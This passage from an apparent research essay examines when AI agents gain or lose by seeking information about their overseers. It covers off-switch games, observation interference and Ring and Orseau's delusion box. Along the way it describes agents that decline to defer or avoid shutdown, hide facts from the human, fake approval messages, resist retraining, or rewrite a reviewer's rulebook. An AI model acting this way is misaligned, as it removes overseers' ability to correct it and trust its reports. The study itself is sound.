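The theorem also assumes that the things the agent might learn form a *partition*, meaning that exactly one of them is true and the agent learns which. Das argues in *The Value of Biased Information* that evidence can fail to form a partition. If evidence can include facts about the outside world, rather than just how things appear, then an agent that conditionalizes on those facts can face an inquiry that is biased towards one answer. The agent can then have good reason to refuse the inquiry.

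Suppose the overseer is equally likely to be lenient, medium or strict, and a quick glance at the rules can exclude only a level two steps away from the true one. The agent learns "not strict" if the overseer is lenient, "not lenient" if the overseer is strict, and nothing if the overseer is medium. Its probability of "medium" therefore rises from one third to one half when "medium" is false and stays at one third when it is true.

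The agent can submit safe work for a reward of 4, or work designed for a medium overseer, which earns 10 if the overseer is medium and nothing otherwise. Without the glance, the designed work has an expected reward of 3.3, so the agent submits the safe work. After the glance, it switches to the designed work in the two cases where that work earns nothing. The average reward falls from 4 to 1.3, and the average Brier score for "medium" worsens from 0.22 to 0.31. An agent that conditionalizes without error can calculate both figures in advance, so it expects the glance to make both worse.

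The example works only if the agent can't tell exactly what it has learned. If it knew that the glance had excluded "strict" and nothing else, it could infer that the overseer was lenient. An agent that reads text can usually check which words it received and treat "the file contains these words" as its evidence, which restores the partition. So this exception probably matters less for agents reading an overseer's files than for people judging by eye.

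### Agents that doubt their own updating

Neth's main argument applies to agents that are not certain they will conditionalize correctly, even if they always do. Neth calls these agents *modest*. The theorem might seem to cover them, because they maximize expected utility, have exact probabilities and receive evidence that forms a partition.

An agent has several reasons to be modest about whether it will conditionalize. Damage or a malfunction could prevent an AI agent or a person from doing so in the future. People also have evidence that others like them make systematic errors, such as ignoring how common something is when they judge whether it is present. And an agent that gave such failures zero probability would stay certain of its own reliability even after finding a serious bug in its code, because conditionalization cannot raise a probability of zero.

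Neth adds a reason specific to computers. Conditionalization is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, a standard way of representing probabilities, which means that no known method does it quickly for all large networks. Even approximating it is NP-hard, and for some continuous quantities no program can conditionalize at all. A real agent would therefore have to rely on approximations that sometimes go wrong, and a capable one would probably know this.

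In one of Neth's examples, Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin or decline to bet. A correct bet wins $1 and an incorrect one loses $2. She may see the first toss before choosing. Ann knows that the tosses are independent, but she thinks there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy, in which case a first toss of heads would make her 90% confident of tails on the second. She would then accept a bet that, by her present probabilities, loses 50 cents on average. Seeing the first toss is worth −ε/2 dollars to her, so she will refuse to look if ε is above zero.

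The information in that example was useless to begin with. Neth's second example uses a coin of unknown bias, so the first toss is evidence about the next. After seeing it, Ann should become two-thirds confident that the next toss will match, and she could then make a small bet worth a third of a dollar on average. But she might instead become 90% confident and accept a bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which is worth −$2 by the correct probabilities. If the probability of this mistake is ε, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, so she refuses to look if ε is more than one seventh.

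The strict-or-lenient overseer example works the same way. Suppose cautious work is again worth 6, and the agent misreads the overseer's type with probability e but always believes its reading. A correct reading is worth 7.5 on average. After a misreading, the agent does bold work for a strict overseer, worth 1, or cautious work for a lenient one, worth 6, for an average of 3.5. Looking is therefore worth 7.5(1 − e) + 3.5e = 7.5 − 4e. The agent refuses to look when e exceeds 0.375, because looking is then worth less than the 6 it gets from doing cautious work without looking.

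As misreadings become more common, looking worsens the agent's forecasts before it lowers its rewards. For a bold patch, a correct reading lowers the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09. A backwards reading leaves the forecast 0.8 away from the true frequency and raises the score to 0.73. If a reading is backwards with probability e, the average score after looking is 0.09 + 0.64e, which is worse than 0.25 once e exceeds 0.25.

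| Chance of a backwards reading | Expected reward | Expected Brier score for a bold patch |
|---|---|---|
| (Does not look) | 6.0 | 0.250 |
| 0% | 7.5 | 0.090 |
| 20% | 6.7 | 0.218 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 0.282 |
| 40% | 5.9 | 0.346 |

An agent that expects to misread the type 30% of the time therefore expects looking to make its forecasts less accurate but increase its reward. In the earlier case, the forecasts got worse only because the agent moved to riskier work. Here they get worse even for the same patch. The agent still expects to gain because only one of its two possible mistakes, taking a strict overseer for a lenient one, leaves it worse off than not looking. If it takes a lenient overseer for a strict one, it does the cautious work it would have done without looking.

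The loss of accuracy arises only because the agent will take its reading at face value despite knowing its error rate.

Neth also proves that for every modest agent, there is some set of options for which it would refuse free information. The proof constructs a bet that exploits the expected error. Suppose a strict-looking page should leave the agent's forecast of approval at 0.70, but the agent might jump to 0.75. The agent is then offered a bet that applies only if the page looks strict, and that pays 28 for an approval and costs 72 for a rejection. The bet breaks even at 0.72, so the agent would accept it at 0.75, even though it loses 2 on average at the correct forecast of 0.70. Reading the page can only lead to a bad bet, so the agent would rather not read it.

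The proof assumes that suitable payoffs exist and that the agent's errors are unrelated to which act is best. An agent whose errors happened to bring it closer to the truth might welcome them. Under the second assumption, Neth also shows that an agent's doubt about whether it will update correctly can never increase the value of information. Such doubt may explain why people decline medical tests or avoid checking their investments every day. It can also justify not listening to a manipulative person who only says true things. An agent might likewise avoid files if it suspected that its overseer wrote them to influence it.

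### When the human's answer may be wrong

Neth's second argument leaves all the assumptions of Good's theorem in place. Rob is again fairly confident that Alice will like the hotel, with a range from −10 to 90, so booking is worth 40. But now there is a probability ε that the answer Rob gets is the opposite of what Alice wants. The line might be noisy, or Alice might be lying or deceiving herself. If Rob asks and does whatever the answer indicates, the expected utility is

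0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%, so Rob does better to book without asking. The threshold depends heavily on Rob's confidence. With the original range of −40 to 60, asking would be worth 18 − 26ε, and Rob would still ask at error rates up to about 31%.

Rob is refusing to be bound by Alice's answer, which is different from refusing information. If Rob could hear her answer and still choose freely, listening would be worth at least 40 whatever the error rate. Deferring is worth less because Rob gives up the option of booking after she refuses. An agent might therefore be willing to read everything about its overseer and still refuse to be bound by the overseer's decision.

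Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already allowed for human error. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they find that its incentive to defer is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains by deferring to a human whose decisions track what is good for her. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. If the robot is certain of U, the variance is zero and only the second term remains, so any chance of a mistaken veto is a reason not to defer.

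*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that if designers make a robot too uncertain, it asks so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when the human has limited rationality, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) find that a robot may sometimes avoid shutdown even with a perfectly rational human, if the two have different information.

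For Neth, the main problem is that whether the robot defers now depends on its prior beliefs. The off-switch game was attractive because designers find it hard to write down what people want, and they wouldn't have to if the robot always deferred. But if the human's answers can be wrong, a robot with a strange prior may confidently ignore her, and a good prior about human preferences is presumably just as hard to write down.

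### How much the exceptions matter

One reply is that designers need not use decision rules that lead agents to turn down free information. Neth thinks this is reasonable but notes that many people care about risk and ambiguity and may want their AI agents to do the same. The reply works best for agents that use risk-weighted utility or imprecise probabilities. But an agent can doubt its own updating under any decision rule. A designer could remove those doubts only by making the agent certain of its own reliability, and the agent then could not recognize its own faults.

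A small doubt makes the agent refuse information only when the possible gain is small relative to the possible loss. Another reply, that small doubts matter only when little is at stake, is therefore nearly right, but the loss itself can be enormous. Suppose that, compared with not looking, a correct reading would gain the agent G and a backwards reading would lose it L. The agent refuses when its doubt, e, is more than G/(G + L). In the strict-or-lenient example, G is 1.5 and L is 2.5, so the threshold is 0.375. If cautious work earned 8.5, G would be only 0.25 and L would be 3.75, so a doubt of just over 6% would be enough. With a doubt of 1%, the agent refuses only if L is more than 99 times G.

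Neth similarly argues that an agent that almost always defers might still fail to ask before some irreversible step, such as a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange. He also sees no good reason to assume that such failures would be rare, since people often send misleading signals about what they want. But his argument shows only that deference isn't guaranteed, not how often real agents would refuse to defer or turn down free information.

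An agent that doubts its ability to interpret what it reads doesn't have to refuse information. It could ask another program to check its conclusions, or limit in advance how much a page can change its forecast, if it can trust itself to keep to that limit. An agent refuses only because it expects to make errors, so one that overrates its ability, like the earlier regression learner, would keep seeking information.

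## Overseers who respond to being observed

An agent can read its overseer's plans correctly, draw the right conclusions and still do worse than if it hadn't looked, if the overseer finds out and changes the plans. Good's theorem doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that looking changes only what the agent knows.

Suppose an overseer tests an agent every day on either debugging or documentation, and the agent has time to prepare for only one. The agent passes if it prepared for the one tested. The overseer plans to test debugging on 80% of days and records each day's choice in a file the evening before. If the access log shows that the agent has opened the file, the overseer secretly chooses again by tossing a fair coin.

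| What the agent does | Forecast of passing | Tests passed | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the plan closed and prepares debugging | 0.8 | 80% | 0.16 |
| Reads the plan without the overseer noticing | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Reads the plan and expects the coin toss | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Reads the plan and trusts it, despite the coin toss | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |

An agent that foresees the coin toss doesn't look at the plan, because looking would lower its success rate from 80% to 50% and worsen its score from 0.16 to 0.25. An agent that treats the overseer as fixed looks because it expects to pass every test afterward. It then passes only half of them, and its score is even worse than 0.25 because it was certain each time. This is an unexpected loss. The agent will probably fail a test within a day or two and learn that something is wrong, but it won't be able to tell from the failure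 alone whether the overseer reacted or the plan was out of date.

The harm comes from the overseer giving up a predictable habit. If the overseer chose again with the old odds of 80 to 20, an agent that foresaw this would prepare debugging and lose nothing by having looked. If the overseer notices a look with probability d, an agent that reads the plan and follows it passes with probability 1 − d/2, which is better than 80% when d is below 40%.

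In this example, success and accuracy rise and fall together, but they may not when the tests carry unequal rewards. Suppose passing a debugging test earns 1 and passing a documentation test earns 3. Without opening the plan, the agent prepares for debugging, which has an expected reward of 0.8, rather than documentation, which has 0.6. If the overseer always notices when the agent opens the plan, opening it makes a documentation test more likely and raises the expected reward of preparing for one to 1.5. The agent would open the plan in order to be caught, although it knows that its forecast of the day's test will worsen from 0.16 to 0.25. The plan's contents are useless to the agent because the overseer will discard the plan. The agent gains only because looking changes what the overseer does, so in Carey's terms the look has value of control rather than value of information.

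### When information hurts in games

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Ponssard (1976), in *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations*, explains that the usual theory of the value of information needs changes in such settings because investigating one part of the world may change another part, namely the competitors.

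To see how this can hurt, suppose two agents take the daily test and the overseer picks each skill equally often. The second agent sees what the first has prepared before it chooses. An agent earns 10 if it alone has the tested skill, but if both have it, each earns 4. When neither knows the plan, the second agent prepares the skill that the first did not, because this earns 5 on average and copying earns 2. Each agent therefore expects to earn 5.

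Now suppose the first agent reads the plan and the second knows this. The first prepares the tested skill, because the other skill would earn it nothing. The second prepares the same skill, and both earn 4. The first agent would have been better off without access to the plan. If the first agent had read the plan secretly, the second would have prepared the other skill and the first would have earned 10.

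Game theorists often cite *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) for the point that a player may do better by giving up useful information. The paper is about an outsider, the "maven", who knows something relevant to a game but does not play in it. The maven can make certain outcomes the only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players, and the paper derives the value of the maven's information from the set of such outcomes. A developer who decides what an agent and its grader may know about each other is in a similar position.

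Neyman (1991) objects in *The Positive Value of Information* that the usual argument compares the equilibria of two different games. He embeds both situations in one larger game and shows that a player cannot be worse off at equilibrium if that player's information improves and nobody else's changes. The two-skills example fits this result, because the agent gains when it reads the plan unnoticed and loses only when the overseer learns that the agent has read it.

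However, secrecy would not help an agent whose overseer assumes it has looked. If looking takes no effort and leaves no trace, a cautious overseer may expect the agent to look every day, and so toss the coin every day. The agent would then pass half its tests whether it looked or not. It would pass 80% if it could prove that it had no access to the plan, so it could benefit from having the file locked.

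*Positive value of information in games* (Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues, 2003) gives a condition under which more information can help every player. The condition is that, with the better information, one achievable combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other. That combination is then an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more, though the players might still settle on a worse equilibrium. The paper also shows that if a range of possible payoffs contains no such combination, some game with that range has a player who prefers an equilibrium with less information.

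An agent and an overseer with identical payoffs always meet the condition, because whatever is best for one is best for the other. The agent and overseer in the two-skills example don't meet it. The agent wants to pass, while the overseer wants to find out what the agent can do without advance notice.

### Better information and less deference

Even when an AI and a human share a goal, better information can make the AI less willing to let the human decide. Garber and colleagues show this in their version of the off-switch game, where the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. As in the original game, the AI can wait for the human's decision instead of acting.

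In one of their examples, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of an operating system, each equally likely, and the AI cannot see which. The AI has written code that is equally likely to be of type A or type B, and only the AI knows the type. Not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs for both of them:

| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
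| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human knows only the first digit of her version. The AI then does best to wait, whichever type of code it has. She allows the code if she has version 2.0 and vetoes it otherwise, so the average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now suppose she knows the full version number. If the AI still waited every time, she would allow the code on versions 1.1 and 2.0, for an average payoff of 7/6. But they can do better if the AI runs code A at once and waits only with code B. The AI then defers to her half as often as it did when she knew less. When it waits, she infers that the code is type B, so she vetoes it only on version 1.0. The average payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3.

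If the AI could look up the version number itself, it would know everything relevant. It could then run the code only in the four favorable cases, for an average of 10/6, and would never need to wait. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one party has no useful information that the other lacks, the better-informed party can make all the decisions without any loss.

Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues prove that in some games an AI with less information waits less often, so limiting what an agent can see is not a reliable way to make it defer. Letting the AI send the human more messages can also make it wait less, even though messages reduce the difference between what the AI and the human know.

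More information never lowers the average payoff that the human and the AI get when they play optimally together. Garber and colleagues argue that less deference could still matter because the payoff in the model may leave out some of what the human wants, so an AI that avoids her veto to maximize that payoff could do harm. They leave open how often such examples arise in practice, and their game has a single round in which the AI can ask the human without penalty.

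The result about payoffs also depends on how the human interprets the AI's behavior. If she ignores what she could infer from the AI's waiting, giving her more information can lower the payoff. An AI that shared her goals could then have reason to keep her less informed.

### Helping an overseer by hiding something

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies when an AI assistant would limit what a human sees. In its games, the AI and the human have the same reward, but the AI has to learn what the human wants. An action *interferes with observations* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human more information, in Blackwell's sense.

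In one example, the human asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics processors. Some versions don't work with her other software. The AI knows which ones, but it can only remove versions from the list before she sees it. She earns 1 for installing a version that works and 0 otherwise. If five versions are available and two work, she earns 0.4 on average by picking from the full list at random. If the AI removes the three that don't work, she always earns 1.

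Each removal hides the fact that a certain version is available. Yet Emmons and colleagues show that every optimal pair of strategies in this example includes such removals. This result is compatible with the principle that free information never hurts, though this is clear only when one considers the AI's whole *policy*, its rule for what to do in every situation. If the human knows that the AI removes only the versions that don't work, she can tell from the shorter list which versions do work, which she couldn't tell from the full list.

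Emmons and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has at least one optimal pair of policies in which the AI does not interfere at the level of the whole policy. If the AI's policy in an optimal pair withholds information, that policy can be replaced with a more informative one that has the same effects on the world. The human could add noise to what she now sees and then act as before, so the payoff need not fall. The full proof must also rule out an endless series of ever more informative policies.

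A developer who catches an AI hiding a fact therefore can't conclude from that alone that its goals conflict with the human's. But an AI usually has better options. If the AI in the example could message the human, it could tell her which versions work and leave the list alone. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the AI can send the human unlimited information, there is an optimal pair of policies for the two in which no individual action by the AI interferes with what the human observes.

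Their next example bears more directly on agents that want to learn about their overseers. An AI will later have to choose a computer for a human, and it doesn't know whether she prefers one built for graphics processing or one built for ordinary computation. She cares a lot about this difference. Right now she is choosing between two ordinary computers with chips from different makers, a difference she cares about only a little. If the AI makes one of them look like a graphics computer, her choice will reveal which type she prefers. The AI learns about its overseer by misleading her about her options and watching what she chooses.

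This interference is useful only because the human picks the computer she likes better. She could instead use her choice as a code, picking the first computer to mean "graphics" and the second to mean "ordinary". That would make interference unnecessary, but people are unlikely to do this. Letting the human and the AI send each other messages would solve the problem more naturally.

Human error can provide another reason to withhold information. Suppose a person must choose between two command options. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. She can learn both values from a full manual, but a short summary shows only which option is better. If she reads the summary, she values the better option at 4, its average. Emmons and colleagues assume that she chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to its expected value, so she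 makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. On average, she gets about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. With the manual, she makes fewer mistakes when the better option is worth 7, but this doesn't make up for the extra mistakes she makes when it is worth 1.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

An overseer may also respond to an agent's ability to predict it, before the agent has looked at anything. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses a game credited to Vladimir Slepnev. A human and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both receive nothing. The AI can simulate the human completely.

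The human doesn't know exactly how the AI works, but has heard that it is a very good predictor. So the human writes 9, expecting the AI to foresee this and write 1. The AI does, because any larger number would earn it nothing. It predicts the human perfectly, with a Brier score of 0, but earns only $1. If neither could predict the other, they might well have settled on $5 each. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent.

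The *Agent Simulates Predictor* problem has the same structure. It is based on Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take either the first of two boxes or both. The first box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The second always holds $1,000. In this version, the predictor reasons from general facts about how the agent decides and how much computing power it has, without simulating the agent in detail. The agent can simulate the predictor and so find out whether the first box holds the million.

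Once the agent knows the prediction, taking both boxes earns it an extra $1,000 either way, so it takes both. The predictor can work this out in advance, so it leaves the first box empty and the agent gets only $1,000. An agent that couldn't simulate the predictor, and that the predictor expected to take one box, would have earned $1 million.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal model in which the agent looks for proofs about what each action would earn. It goes through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest and takes the first action it can prove will earn the payoff it is considering. In one version, the agent has stronger axioms than the predictor but can search only for proofs up to a certain length. It can prove that the prediction will match its choice without first learning the prediction, so it takes one box and gets the million.

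In the other version, the predictor has the stronger axioms and the agent can search without limit. The agent can then work out the prediction itself, and it proves that taking both boxes is better whatever the prediction is. The predictor proves this will happen and leaves the box empty. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* reaches the same result for agents with even greater idealized powers of proof.

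Perhaps the agent should not run the simulation. If the predictor could foresee this, the agent would face the ordinary Newcomb problem, where it could take one box and earn a million. In the two-skills example, the agent also did best by leaving the plan closed. But it is hard to state a general decision theory under which an agent would hold back in these cases. The agents in the formal models search every proof within their reach and cannot decide to stop thinking.

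Another approach is *policy selection*, which Soares and Fallenstein recommend for related problems. The agent chooses the best complete plan for responding to whatever it might observe, and then follows it, instead of choosing the best action after each observation. An agent with the policy "take one box whatever the simulation shows" would earn a million if the predictor recognized that policy. In the number game, the policy "write 5 whatever the human writes" would give a human who understood it a reason to write 5. A human who did not know of this policy, or did not believe it, might still write 9, and both the human and the agent would get nothing.

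Policy selection also does not fully solve the problem, because the AI in the number game already uses it and still writes 1. The method governs how an agent treats observations, but the AI learns the human's number through its own calculations, possibly before it has chosen a policy. It would have to set aside some of its own conclusions when choosing. Decision theorists have not found a general way to do this without creating other problems.

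Some people deny that the agent makes a mistake. By the time it chooses, the money is either in the box or not, so they see no reason to leave $1,000 behind. In the losing version of the formal model, the agent also cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that it is right to take both boxes. But the predictor left the box empty because of how the agent makes decisions, and an agent with a different method would have earned more. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge the choice or the method behind it. A developer designing an agent that many overseers will study has good reason to judge the method.

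Even an imperfect predictor can create problems of this kind. Soares and Fallenstein point out that accuracy of, say, 90% is enough, and that programmers who know an agent's workings well might reach it.

### Agents and overseers that predict each other

In all these cases, the agent's best choice depends on what the overseer expects, and the overseer's expectations depend on what the agent will choose. Each may have to predict the other's predictions, and so on without end. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that can do this consistently.

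A standard model of a learning agent separates the agent from its surroundings. The agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions, but not the actions themselves. Meulemans and colleagues instead describe *embedded Bayesian agents*, whose hypotheses are about whole universes that include the agents themselves. These agents also predict their own actions, so they can take into account that others are forming beliefs about them.

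The agent's predictions can become accurate only if its hypotheses have a *grain of truth*, meaning that they include the universe the agent is actually in. Its predictions then converge on the true probabilities, even if the other agents keep learning and changing. In the two-skills example, the agent that treats its overseer as fixed fails this condition because none of its hypotheses allows the overseer to react. If it gave even 1% probability to "the overseer tosses a coin after I look" and the rest to "the plan never changes", it would become certain of the coin toss after its first failed test.

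The condition is much harder to meet when the overseer is as complex as the agent, because the agent's hypotheses must include an overseer whose own hypotheses include the agent. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may consult the device. They show that agents with such an oracle can consider every computable universe and still predict one another consistently, at every level of reasoning about each other's reasoning. Nobody could run such an agent on a real computer, but Meulemans and colleagues offer it as a possible ideal for practical systems to approximate.

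Consistent predictions can still be very uncertain. An embedded agent would learn that it passes half its tests after the overseer notices it looking, but its expected Brier score would remain 0.25 because the coin toss is random.

The agent may also stay wrong about the results of actions it never tries. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs. Suppose an agent believes that its overseer checks the access log every day, but the overseer never does. The agent leaves the plan closed and correctly forecasts an 80% chance of passing. It could pass every test by reading the plan, but it will never observe anything that shows this.

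An embedded agent can sometimes learn about its overseer by using its own behavior as evidence, without opening any files. Meulemans and colleagues show that when agents are similar, for example because they share a base model, agents that take the similarity into account predict better on average than agents that don't. A coding agent whose grader runs on the same model might predict the verdict by considering how it would grade the patch. This would leave nothing in the access log for the overseer to react to. But the grader could use the same method to predict the agent, including whether it would open the plan if it had the chance.

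## How an agent's objective changes what it looks for

Most of the agents discussed so far aim to win their overseer's approval. An agent might instead aim to predict its overseer correctly, to learn as much as possible, or to find out what its overseer wants it to do. These aims give an agent quite different reasons to read the reviewer's rulebook or not to read it.

### Four agents that can edit what they see

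Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, compared four idealized agents. Each considers all the computable environments that fit its experience and takes the action with the highest expected utility. They differ mainly in what gives them utility:

- The *reward-seeking* agent's utility at each step is the reward contained in its latest observation.
- The *goal-seeking* agent gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal. The longer this takes, the less it counts.
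- The *prediction-seeking* agent gets 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The *knowledge-seeking* agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can by some distant date. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the environments that fit its history h.

Ring and Orseau then gave each agent a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's senses. The agent writes a program for the box and sees the program's output instead of the real observation. A coding agent would have something similar if it could edit the messages containing the reviewer's verdicts.

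The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step once it is confident enough that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, a probability above 1/(2 − r̄) that the box exists is enough, which is two thirds when r̄ is 0.5. The goal-seeking agent makes the box show the shortest series of observations that counts as success, if this is quicker than really succeeding. The prediction-seeking agent replaces its observations of the world with a sequence so simple that it always predicts correctly. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because a sequence it wrote itself can't rule out any hypotheses about the world outside.

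These conclusions depend on defining utility by what the agent observes. A fake message of approval can satisfy an agent that wants to see such a message, but not one that wants the reviewer to actually approve its patch. Ring and Orseau mostly give arguments rather than full proofs, and no real computer could run their agents.

An agent that can fake its approvals no longer needs the rulebook to earn them, but it may still want to know about its overseer. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent that only wants to keep its code intact, because the fake rewards last only until something changes the agent. Such an agent would care little about the reviewer's opinion of its patches but a lot about any plan to retrain it or shut it down. It can still look for such plans because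 it has to fake only its reward, not its other observations.

### Rewarding correct predictions

The prediction-seeking agent has to replace everything it observes, so it cannot see threats. Looking at the real world would help it survive but would also cause prediction errors. Ring and Orseau call this its "cruel dilemma". The agent might accept worse predictions for a while so that it survives to make more correct ones later.

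Even without a delusion box, an agent can choose situations that are easy to predict. Suppose the agent whose overseer is either strict or lenient earns one point for every verdict it predicts correctly and nothing for approval. Both types of overseer approve all cautious work, so the agent is always right if it submits only cautious patches. With bold patches, it would be right half the time without knowing the overseer's type and 90% of the time after learning it. The agent therefore submits cautious patches and has no reason to inspect the overseer's internals, even if it could do so without giving anything up.

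An agent rewarded for accurately predicting its overseer's verdicts on patches would read the overseer's rules if the developer chose the patches and included some bold ones. The reward makes an agent study its overseer only if the agent can't switch to predicting something easier. It can also give the agent a reason to tamper with the rules. If the agent could edit the rulebook, it could replace all the rules with "reject everything" and would then predict the verdict on any patch.

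### Curiosity and noise

Developers sometimes want an agent to look for things it can't predict. In a maze where only the exit gives a reward, an agent that moves at random may never find it. One remedy is an extra reward that the agent generates for itself, so that its total reward at step t is

rₜ = external rewardₜ + β × intrinsic rewardₜ

where β sets the weight of the second term. *Curiosity* methods often use the agent's own prediction error as the intrinsic reward. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, list several versions. One, by Pathak and colleagues, is

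‖φ(s′) − φ̂(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is a numerical summary of the next situation, and φ̂(s′) is the agent's prediction of that summary. The agent goes where it predicts badly. As it learns, its errors there shrink, and it moves on to something new.

This works as long as the errors come from ignorance. More experience reduces ignorance (*epistemic uncertainty*) but not pure chance (*aleatoric uncertainty*). If the maze contains a television showing static, the agent will never learn to predict the picture, so it may stay and watch (the *noisy-TV problem*). *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) makes the general point that standard methods of this kind concentrate on the more random parts of an environment.

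Now suppose the reviewer decides borderline patches by tossing a fair coin. Once the agent knows the reviewer's type, its expected Brier score is 0.09 for a bold patch and 0 for a cautious patch, but it stays at 0.25 for a borderline patch however many verdicts the agent sees. An agent rewarded for its own prediction errors would keep submitting borderline patches. Its forecasts would get worse on average, although it would have no false beliefs about the reviewer. With access to the reviewer's files, it might read the rules once and then spend its time reading a list of random serial numbers, which it can't predict.

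### Rewarding information gain

An agent can avoid this trap if its reward depends on what it learns. Suppose it has several hypotheses about its overseer. It gives each hypothesis ν a probability w(ν), and each hypothesis gives an observation e a probability ν(e). The agent's overall probability for e is then

ξ(e) = Σ_ν w(ν) ν(e)

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, compares two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent. The *entropy-seeking* agent resembles Ring and Orseau's. It looks for observations with the highest expected surprise, which for a single observation is

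Σₑ ξ(e) log₂(1/ξ(e))

The *information-seeking* agent, which Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter introduced in 2013, maximizes *information gain*, the expected fall in its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true:

Σ_ν w(ν) Σₑ ν(e) log₂(ν(e)/ξ(e))

Surprise and information gain are both measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of surprise. Surprise equals information gain plus the average randomness that would remain if the agent already knew which hypothesis was true. In a world without chance, that remaining randomness would be zero, so the two agents would seek the same observations.

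A coin toss has a surprise of one bit but an information gain of zero. Heads has a probability of 0.5 under every hypothesis about the overseer, so ν(e)/ξ(e) is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If the agent doesn't know the overseer's type, it gives approval of a bold patch a probability of 0.5, so the verdict also has a surprise of one bit. But the probability of approval is 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under the other, so the information gain is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits.

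| Observation | Surprise, type unknown | Surprise, type known | Information gain, type unknown | Information gain, type known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook that states the type | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Verdict on a bold patch | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Verdict on a cautious patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The information-seeking agent opens the rulebook first, then loses interest because it has nothing left to learn about the overseer's type. An entropy-seeking agent that considers one observation at a time is at first indifferent between the rulebook, a bold patch and a coin toss. Once it knows the type, it always prefers the coin toss.

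If there is no rulebook, the information-seeking agent submits a bold patch because it will learn from the verdict. It could forecast the verdict on a cautious patch perfectly, so submitting one would teach it nothing. Choosing the bold patch worsens its expected Brier score from 0 to 0.25. A reward-seeking agent may make the same choice, but because bold work brings more reward.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) tested approximations of these agents in small simulated mazes, each with a dispenser that paid a reward at random. When the dispenser's location was the only thing the agents didn't know, the entropy-seeking agents found it and stayed, because its payouts were the only randomness left. The information-seeking agent had nothing more to learn, so it wandered about and explored slightly more than they did. When the agents also had to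 learn the layout, the information-seeking agent explored considerably more than the others. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes a demonstration with a noise-emitting tile next to the starting position. The entropy-seeking agents watch the tile and stop exploring, while the information-seeking agent ignores it.

Information gain is hard to calculate in larger problems. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* concludes that it remains difficult to estimate efficiently and to use in difficult tasks. Hou and colleagues propose a substitute that measures *learning progress*:

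intrinsic reward = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

Both models predict a coin toss equally badly, so on average the agent gets no reward for watching one. Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions including normally distributed noise, this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They report that their agent explored more of a noisy 3D maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents with other intrinsic rewards.

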